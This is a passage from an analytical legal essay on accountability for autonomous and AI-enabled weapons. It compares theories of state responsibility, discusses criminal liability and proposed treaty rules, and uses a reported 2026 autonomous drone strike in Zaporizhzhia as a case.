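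Machines are far from certain to reach this standard. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a system's reliability must be judged for a particular task and user. A system might be excellent at intercepting rockets but poor at distinguishing refugees carrying machetes from raiders.

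Pacholska's definition of a FAWS creates a further difficulty for Alpha. If the weapon can change its own rules beyond the framework set for it, a good test record is weak evidence of what it will do next. A commander who fielded it among civilians could hardly claim to have foreseen that it would engage only lawful targets. The finding of a breach is fairly secure for this kind of weapon, but it would not necessarily apply to an accurate and predictable system that also fires without confirmation.

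### The weapon as an agent of the state

Pacholska, who previously spent two years as a legal adviser at the Polish armed forces' General Command (Asser Institute, 2022), is uneasy about making the commander the necessary link between the weapon and the state. If a highly complex FAWS passed its legal review but malfunctioned when the commander used it in conditions like those of the tests, she thinks it would be unfair for the commander to face military justice so that the state can be held responsible.

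International law has no general rules on a state's responsibility for its objects, although special regimes cover space objects and hazardous activities. Pacholska therefore proposes reading Article 4 of ARSIWA as if it covered "organs or agents", and treating the FAWS as an agent. The weapon's conduct would then be directly attributable to the state, even without a wrongful act by the commander. Pacholska presents this as a proposal for how the law should develop, and no state or court has yet put it into practice.

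The commentary to ARSIWA uses the phrase "organs or agents" but does not define an agent. In 1949 the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska acknowledges that the judges had humans in mind, but sees no reason why the definition could not extend to objects. This reading stretches the definition considerably, given the word "person" and the commentary's statement that an act of the state must involve a human being. States could agree to it, but a claimant could not safely rely on it today.

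The proposal solves attribution but leaves breach open. If breaching the rule of distinction requires intent, it is unclear whose intent would count when the conduct at issue is the weapon's rather than the commander's. A machine has no honest belief about the villagers, and perhaps no intent to attack civilians either. If the rule is objective, the state could be responsible without proof that the commander was at fault. Pacholska recognises that applying the rules on state organs to non-human agents needs more research.

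A state can also be held responsible without the commander being punished. The fairness problem is real if an army treats every breach as grounds for discipline, but the army could change that practice without giving weapons a new legal status.

### Where Pacholska, Boutin and Gaeta differ

Unlike Boutin, Pacholska does not require a causal link between human conduct and the breach. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, defends the same position in more detail. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the International Law Commission's rules on attribution, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. Gaeta explains that attribution depends on whether the person was performing a function of the state.

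Gaeta also finds Boutin's use of causation inconsistent. If the decision to activate an air defence system is a sufficient causal link, the decision to deploy a hypothetical independent AI should be too. The objection is strong, at least where an army chooses to use the machine in an attack. Causation still matters for reparation, which a state owes only for injury that its wrongful act caused.

For existing weapons, the DILEMA researchers Boutin and Pacholska both rely on Article 4 and the conduct of humans who act as state organs, but they differ over the hypothetical machine. Boutin considers Article 8, which depends on the state's instructions, direction or control. That is an awkward test for a weapon whose main feature is that it escapes control. Boutin would also add Article 7 for a disobedient machine, but Gaeta objects that this article applies only to conduct attributed under Articles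 4 to 6. Pacholska avoids both problems by relying on Article 4, since the weapon's status as an agent would be enough to attribute its conduct to the state.

Pacholska cites Boutin for a similar reading of ARSIWA but is more willing to adopt it. Pacholska treats "agent" as a technical label in the law of state responsibility, and denies that applying the label to a weapon would give the weapon the moral agency that worries Boutin or make it a subject of international law.

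Gaeta considers this construction unnecessary because such weapons, however independent, remain tools of the armed forces that use them, and the rules on prohibited attacks bind the parties to the conflict directly. So the question of whether an unintended attack is attributable to the state that used the weapon "simply does not arise". Gaeta calls doubts about this "a dangerous intellectual exercise", because states could blame unpredictable software for attacks they had launched.

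This criticism is somewhat unfair to Boutin, who also concludes that states are responsible for the use of military AI and raises the Article 8 solution only with reservations. But Gaeta's approach is the simplest of the three for a claimant, who only has to show that Alpha's armed forces carried out the attack, without tracing each official's contribution or treating the machine as an agent.

Gaeta and Pacholska agree that Alpha is responsible in Variant II but disagree about Variant I. In Gaeta's view, an attack on civilians is a violation even if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake, so the villagers would have a claim in both cases. Gaeta's reading also answers Pacholska's concern about fairness, since the state would be responsible even if the commander had done nothing wrong. They disagree about what the principle of distinction requires, and no rule of attribution can resolve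 that.

### Faulty intelligence and the project's findings

Pacholska ends with faulty or incomplete intelligence, a more common problem than autonomous weapons. She describes it as the most frequent cause of the harm that IHL is meant to prevent, and AI increasingly helps to produce intelligence. Suppose Alpha's surveillance software had wrongly reported a Beta unit moving towards the base, and the commander had fired on the villagers because of that report. Pacholska asks whether this would be a mistake of fact, a technical error, or both.

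If the error is a mistake of fact, lawyers would examine whether the commander reasonably trusted the report. If it is a technical error, the state may have an easier defence, because lawyers traditionally do not regard harm from such errors as a breach of IHL. Pacholska warns against applying that view to every AI malfunction. United Nations experts criticised the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen because its investigators so often blamed civilian losses on technical error, yet the coalition did not appear to change its procedures.

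A simple mechanical failure may count as *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes compliance materially impossible. Gaeta doubts that cases involving autonomous weapons would easily meet these conditions. A state also cannot use this excuse if it contributed to the situation or assumed the risk of it. An army that knows its software misidentifies a certain share of targets can hardly call the next misidentification unforeseen, even if nobody could predict which target it would be.

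Pacholska's EU project dealt with mistakes more precisely than the article had. According to its CORDIS summary, an attack on civilians does not conform with the principle of distinction, whatever the attackers intended or knew. But it is an internationally wrongful act only if the state cannot show that a reasonable commander with the same information would have considered the target to be military.

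This rule is better for victims than one based on intent. An honest belief would no longer be enough, and the state would have to justify the attack. That makes sense because the army holds the logs and intelligence files. The summary makes this less clear by also calling the commander's intent crucial to whether an attack was legal. In Variant I, Alpha would probably still escape responsibility if it could prove that its checks were as thorough as Pacholska assumes.

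The project also found that there is no agreed technical line between automated and autonomous systems. It found that AI-enabled weapons often comply with IHL better than the systems they replaced, but the summary gives no figures for this. The summary also says that human control over every step of an attack is "either legally required to ensure accountability or ethically superior". That is hard to reconcile with Pacholska's article, in which the commander's decision to field the weapon is enough to make the state responsible. The wording may be a mistake for "neither ... nor".

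## The case that an accountability gap remains

People who say that military AI leaves an accountability gap may mean that no individual can be convicted, that a legally responsible state will never be held to account in practice, or that existing rules do not fit machines that choose their own targets. Boutin's conclusion that there is no gap covers only state responsibility, so it does not address much of this criticism. A Russian drone strike in July 2026 shows how far each complaint is justified.

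### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had flown without any link to an operator. The independent Russian outlets Meduza (*NYT*, 2026) and The Insider (*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026) summarised the report.

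Ukrainian investigators think operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it would pick its final target by itself. Its software could recognise propane tanks. But the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached any tank. If this account is right, the three people died because the drone hit an obstacle on its way to a place that humans had chosen, not because its software mistook anyone for a fighter.

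There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. According to Meduza, the group of about six carried cameras but no antennas and gave off no radio signals. Each drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small civilian Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images and the code showing which objects it would attack. However, all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed belonged to two other drones.

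Neither outlet reports the facts that matter most in law: which unit launched the drone, whether the station supplied the Ukrainian army, and what the planners knew about the people there. The station was probably not an isolated target, since ZN.ua's *Від ранку росіяни завдають ударів по АЗС у Запоріжжі* reported that day that Russian forces had stepped up attacks on petrol stations near the front.

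### Whether anyone can be convicted

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous vessel that patrols a fixed area, mistakes a cruise ship for an enemy warship and sinks it with everyone aboard. A war crime requires someone to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly, so if nobody did, the sinking is not a war crime, even though the result looks exactly like one. Crootof considers such accidents inevitable because these systems are too complex to predict fully and too useful for states to give up.

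The requirement may be even stricter than that. Bo writes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, but *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) describes a continuing dispute over whether recklessness is enough. The answer could determine whether an officer is guilty of a war crime for fielding a drone knowing that it might well hit bystanders.

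In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks of the Zaporizhzhia strike, "Who intended those deaths?" He argues that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. But a prosecutor could start with the choice of target, because deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime and humans chose the petrol station. The legal tests are the same with or without a pilot. If the people who chose the station knew it had no military use, they had the necessary intent before the drone took off. If it was a military objective, the prosecutor would have to show that they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

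The gap is clearer when an army sends a well-tested drone against a lawful target and it kills people nobody had reason to expect there. Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article Bo answers, does not think this problem is new, because a soldier who fires on a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is a tank, commits no war crime either. He thinks the gap matters only if it is larger with autonomous weapons than with human soldiers, and he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

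Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. There are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those of machines, and no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. Humans and software also work together, so their errors can compound. Heller's comparison leaves out how often armies attack. If a weapon halved the error rate but an army used it three times as often, the army would make 50% more mistakes.

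Bo expects criminal law to focus less on intent and more on risk, with courts asking whether the user could have foreseen the harm. Bo also expects the law to put more weight on failures to supervise. When Bo wrote in 2025, there had been no war crimes prosecution over an AI-enabled weapon. Bo also sees a danger that courts will blame the wrong person. Pilots have taken the blame for some aviation accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

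Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. They write about decision-support systems such as Lavender, not weapons that fire alone. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate". The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to have the software properly designed and tested, and the people behind the software would be the ones disciplined. The doctrine is attractive because it has a lower mental standard, under which a commander can be guilty of ignoring what he or she should have known. They would extend this liability to developers and procurement officers.

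The precedents are less helpful than this suggests. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the *Blaškić* case, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard. They held that commanders must have had information that put them on notice of offences, and that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) does use "should have known" for military commanders, so a negligence standard remains arguable there. Even so, a commander may have no warning before a system acting at machine speed kills someone.

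Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, but software cannot form the intent that makes an attack a crime. The doctrine also requires effective control over the subordinate, which a procurement officer rarely has over a system in the field.

Scharf and Bazzy's other route is accessory liability. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel, as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons to the attackers, knowing what they were likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a commander who knowingly relies on a dangerous system contributes to unlawful attacks in a similar way. But Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes, and analysts who honestly trust bad software may not mean to commit any. The proposal is most convincing where the danger was known and large. According to the press accounts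 that Scharf and Bazzy use, the Israeli army adopted Lavender widely although about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

They reject strict criminal liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of intent, knowledge or even negligence. International criminal law has traditionally required moral fault for serious crimes, and a court that abandoned that requirement could imprison an officer for an accident that no amount of care would have prevented.

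Other lawyers reply that none of this is necessary, because the commander who deploys the weapon remains liable for what it does. They are right that the commander's duties continue after the radio link is lost, but only partly right about punishment. Bo and colleagues confirm that courts could convict someone who uses an autonomous weapon knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. They also point out, however, that international law does not make failing to take precautions a crime in itself. An officer who sent a drone to the petrol station without checking who was there might have broken IHL without committing a war crime.

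State responsibility cannot lead to anyone's conviction, but it does cover the failure to carry out the check, because a state is responsible for breaching any IHL rule that binds it, including rules with no criminal penalty. Russia could therefore owe the families reparation even if no officer involved committed a crime.

Crootof proposes making states liable for "war torts", which are serious violations of international humanitarian law, much as accident law makes factory owners pay for injuries they did not intend. States are already legally responsible for such violations, but Crootof argues that the procedures for holding them responsible are undeveloped and that liability should be strict.

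This would not necessarily help the villagers in Pacholska's example. If an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate IHL, there is no serious violation to treat as a war tort. Almost twenty years earlier, Michael Reisman, whom Crootof cites, had proposed that states compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone broke the law of war. His proposal would cover the villagers, but it would be a new obligation.

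### Proving the case and finding a court

The second complaint is that a state can be legally responsible and never face a judgment. One version concerns attribution. Zigane argues that opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed an armed group it supports, such as Hamas, which receives weapons from Iran. The objection is limited to such groups, since Zigane accepts that Article 4 is enough to attribute the conduct of a state's own forces.

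Malik and colleagues make the same distinction for autonomous cyber weapons. Under the strict test for Article 8, even selecting a group's targets and planning its operation may not amount to control, so applying the test to a state's own military would make a claim needlessly harder. The difficulty is therefore real for proxies. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility could give autonomous drones to a militia and let the militia launch them.

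Nothing of the kind has emerged about Zaporizhzhia. If Russian forces launched the drone, its use is attributable to Russia under all three theories, and Ukraine would not have to name the officer involved. Boutin would rely on the decisions to program and launch the drone, Pacholska on the commander who authorised its use, and Gaeta on the fact that the armed forces used it.

It is harder to say whether there was a breach. If the station was civilian and nobody checked, all three would presumably find one. If the planners had checked carefully and reasonably believed that it fuelled army vehicles, Pacholska's exception for honest mistakes might protect Russia, while Gaeta would still find a violation. Russia might also blame a technical fault, because the drone hit a building. That defence looks weak because the system was experimental and, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing it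 in Zaporizhzhia since May, and an army that tests a drone over a city accepts some risk of a crash. Boutin would also ask whether Russia had reviewed the weapon beforehand, as required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party.

To answer these questions, investigators would need Russian planning files and test results. The wreckage can show what the drone was built to attack, but not what the planners believed about the station. Bo and colleagues hope that digital logs will make some investigations easier, and the drone's unencrypted computer supports that hope. But Ukraine was lucky that the computer was unencrypted, and Russia can encrypt the computers in future drones. Scharf and Bazzy add that if software has changed since an attack, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

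Secrecy also weakens domestic oversight. Malik and colleagues examined three cyber operations, including the Stuxnet attack, and found no public record of who had authorised them, even where the technical evidence against a state was strong. They propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared six such bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive that notice today.

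There may also be no court that can hear a claim against a state. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. The ICC can try individuals, but not states, for war crimes committed in Ukraine. The Council of Europe's Register of Damage for Ukraine, set up in 2023, records claims against Russia without deciding them. A government may also pay victims without admitting fault, as the United States did after Kunduz, and then no one rules on whether it broke the law.

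Other states could apply pressure instead by restricting weapons transfers, but Zigane finds them reluctant because of alliances and the money in the arms trade. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, so even as the injured state it may not want a strict precedent.

I think this is the most solid of the three complaints, though little of it is specific to AI. The families would have just as few courts to turn to if a soldier had fired a shell at the station, and AI mainly adds to the problem of evidence.

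### Whether the existing rules fit

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who like Boutin works at the Asser Institute, does not think enforcing the old rules would be enough. He argues that IHL treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision, while in a drone swarm the choice of target emerges from many machines interacting. Learning systems can also behave in ways their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully carry out the assessment that the law requires before an attack. One of his examples is a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker said of such attacks, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

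That remark describes a human decision to select an area and accept that everyone in it would die. The decision can be judged legally by asking who was likely to be there. Much of the op-ed also concerns individual intent, which state responsibility does not generally require. If a weapon is so unpredictable that no commander can foresee what it will attack, its use among civilians is already forbidden under Pacholska's reading of the existing rules.

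His point about jammed drones is stronger. Once a drone has no radio link, its operators can't see the target, so they can't carry out their duty to call off an attack that turns out to be aimed at civilians. A shell can't be recalled either, but it lands within moments, whereas a drone may search for some time while people move about below. It is unclear how far an army may give up in advance its ability to cancel an attack. A new rule could settle this by limiting how long and over what area such a drone may search. The ICRC has gone further, calling for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

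Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons. Boutin would start with states' existing duties, including compliance-by-design, but accepts that strict liability would need new rules. They seem to want similar conduct from defence ministries. The main question is whether ministries will change without a treaty. A government can deny that the general duty to ensure respect for IHL requires a particular test, but that would be harder if a treaty named the test. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, while the duties Boutin relies on already bind Russia.

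His other demand, liability for the companies that build these systems, goes further than Boutin, who argues that states must regulate companies but not that the companies themselves should be liable. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows how hard it can be to decide which company to hold liable. According to The Insider, Nvidia denied selling the module in Russia and said that it could not track devices after resale. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same type in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings from March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

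It would be harsh to make Nvidia pay for the deaths because someone resold a general-purpose computer. Whoever trained the software to recognise propane tanks is a better candidate for liability, but neither outlet names the developer. If the developer was a Russian state body, the claim would again be against Russia. Company liability would probably be more useful where a supplier knowingly builds targeting software and has assets within reach of an independent court.

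### What states have accepted

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. In 2019 their expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a passage quoted by Bo and colleagues. The group's 2022 statement on state responsibility repeated a principle that Zigane traces to its 2017 report. Russia could accept that statement in full and still maintain that the Zaporizhzhia strike was lawful.

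The group's 2026 report covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls it a good start but objects that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people did before the launch counts towards liability. He also criticises the report for assigning no responsibility to technology companies. Boutin, who looks for the state's responsibility in decisions made before the launch, would be less troubled by the first objection.

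On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.
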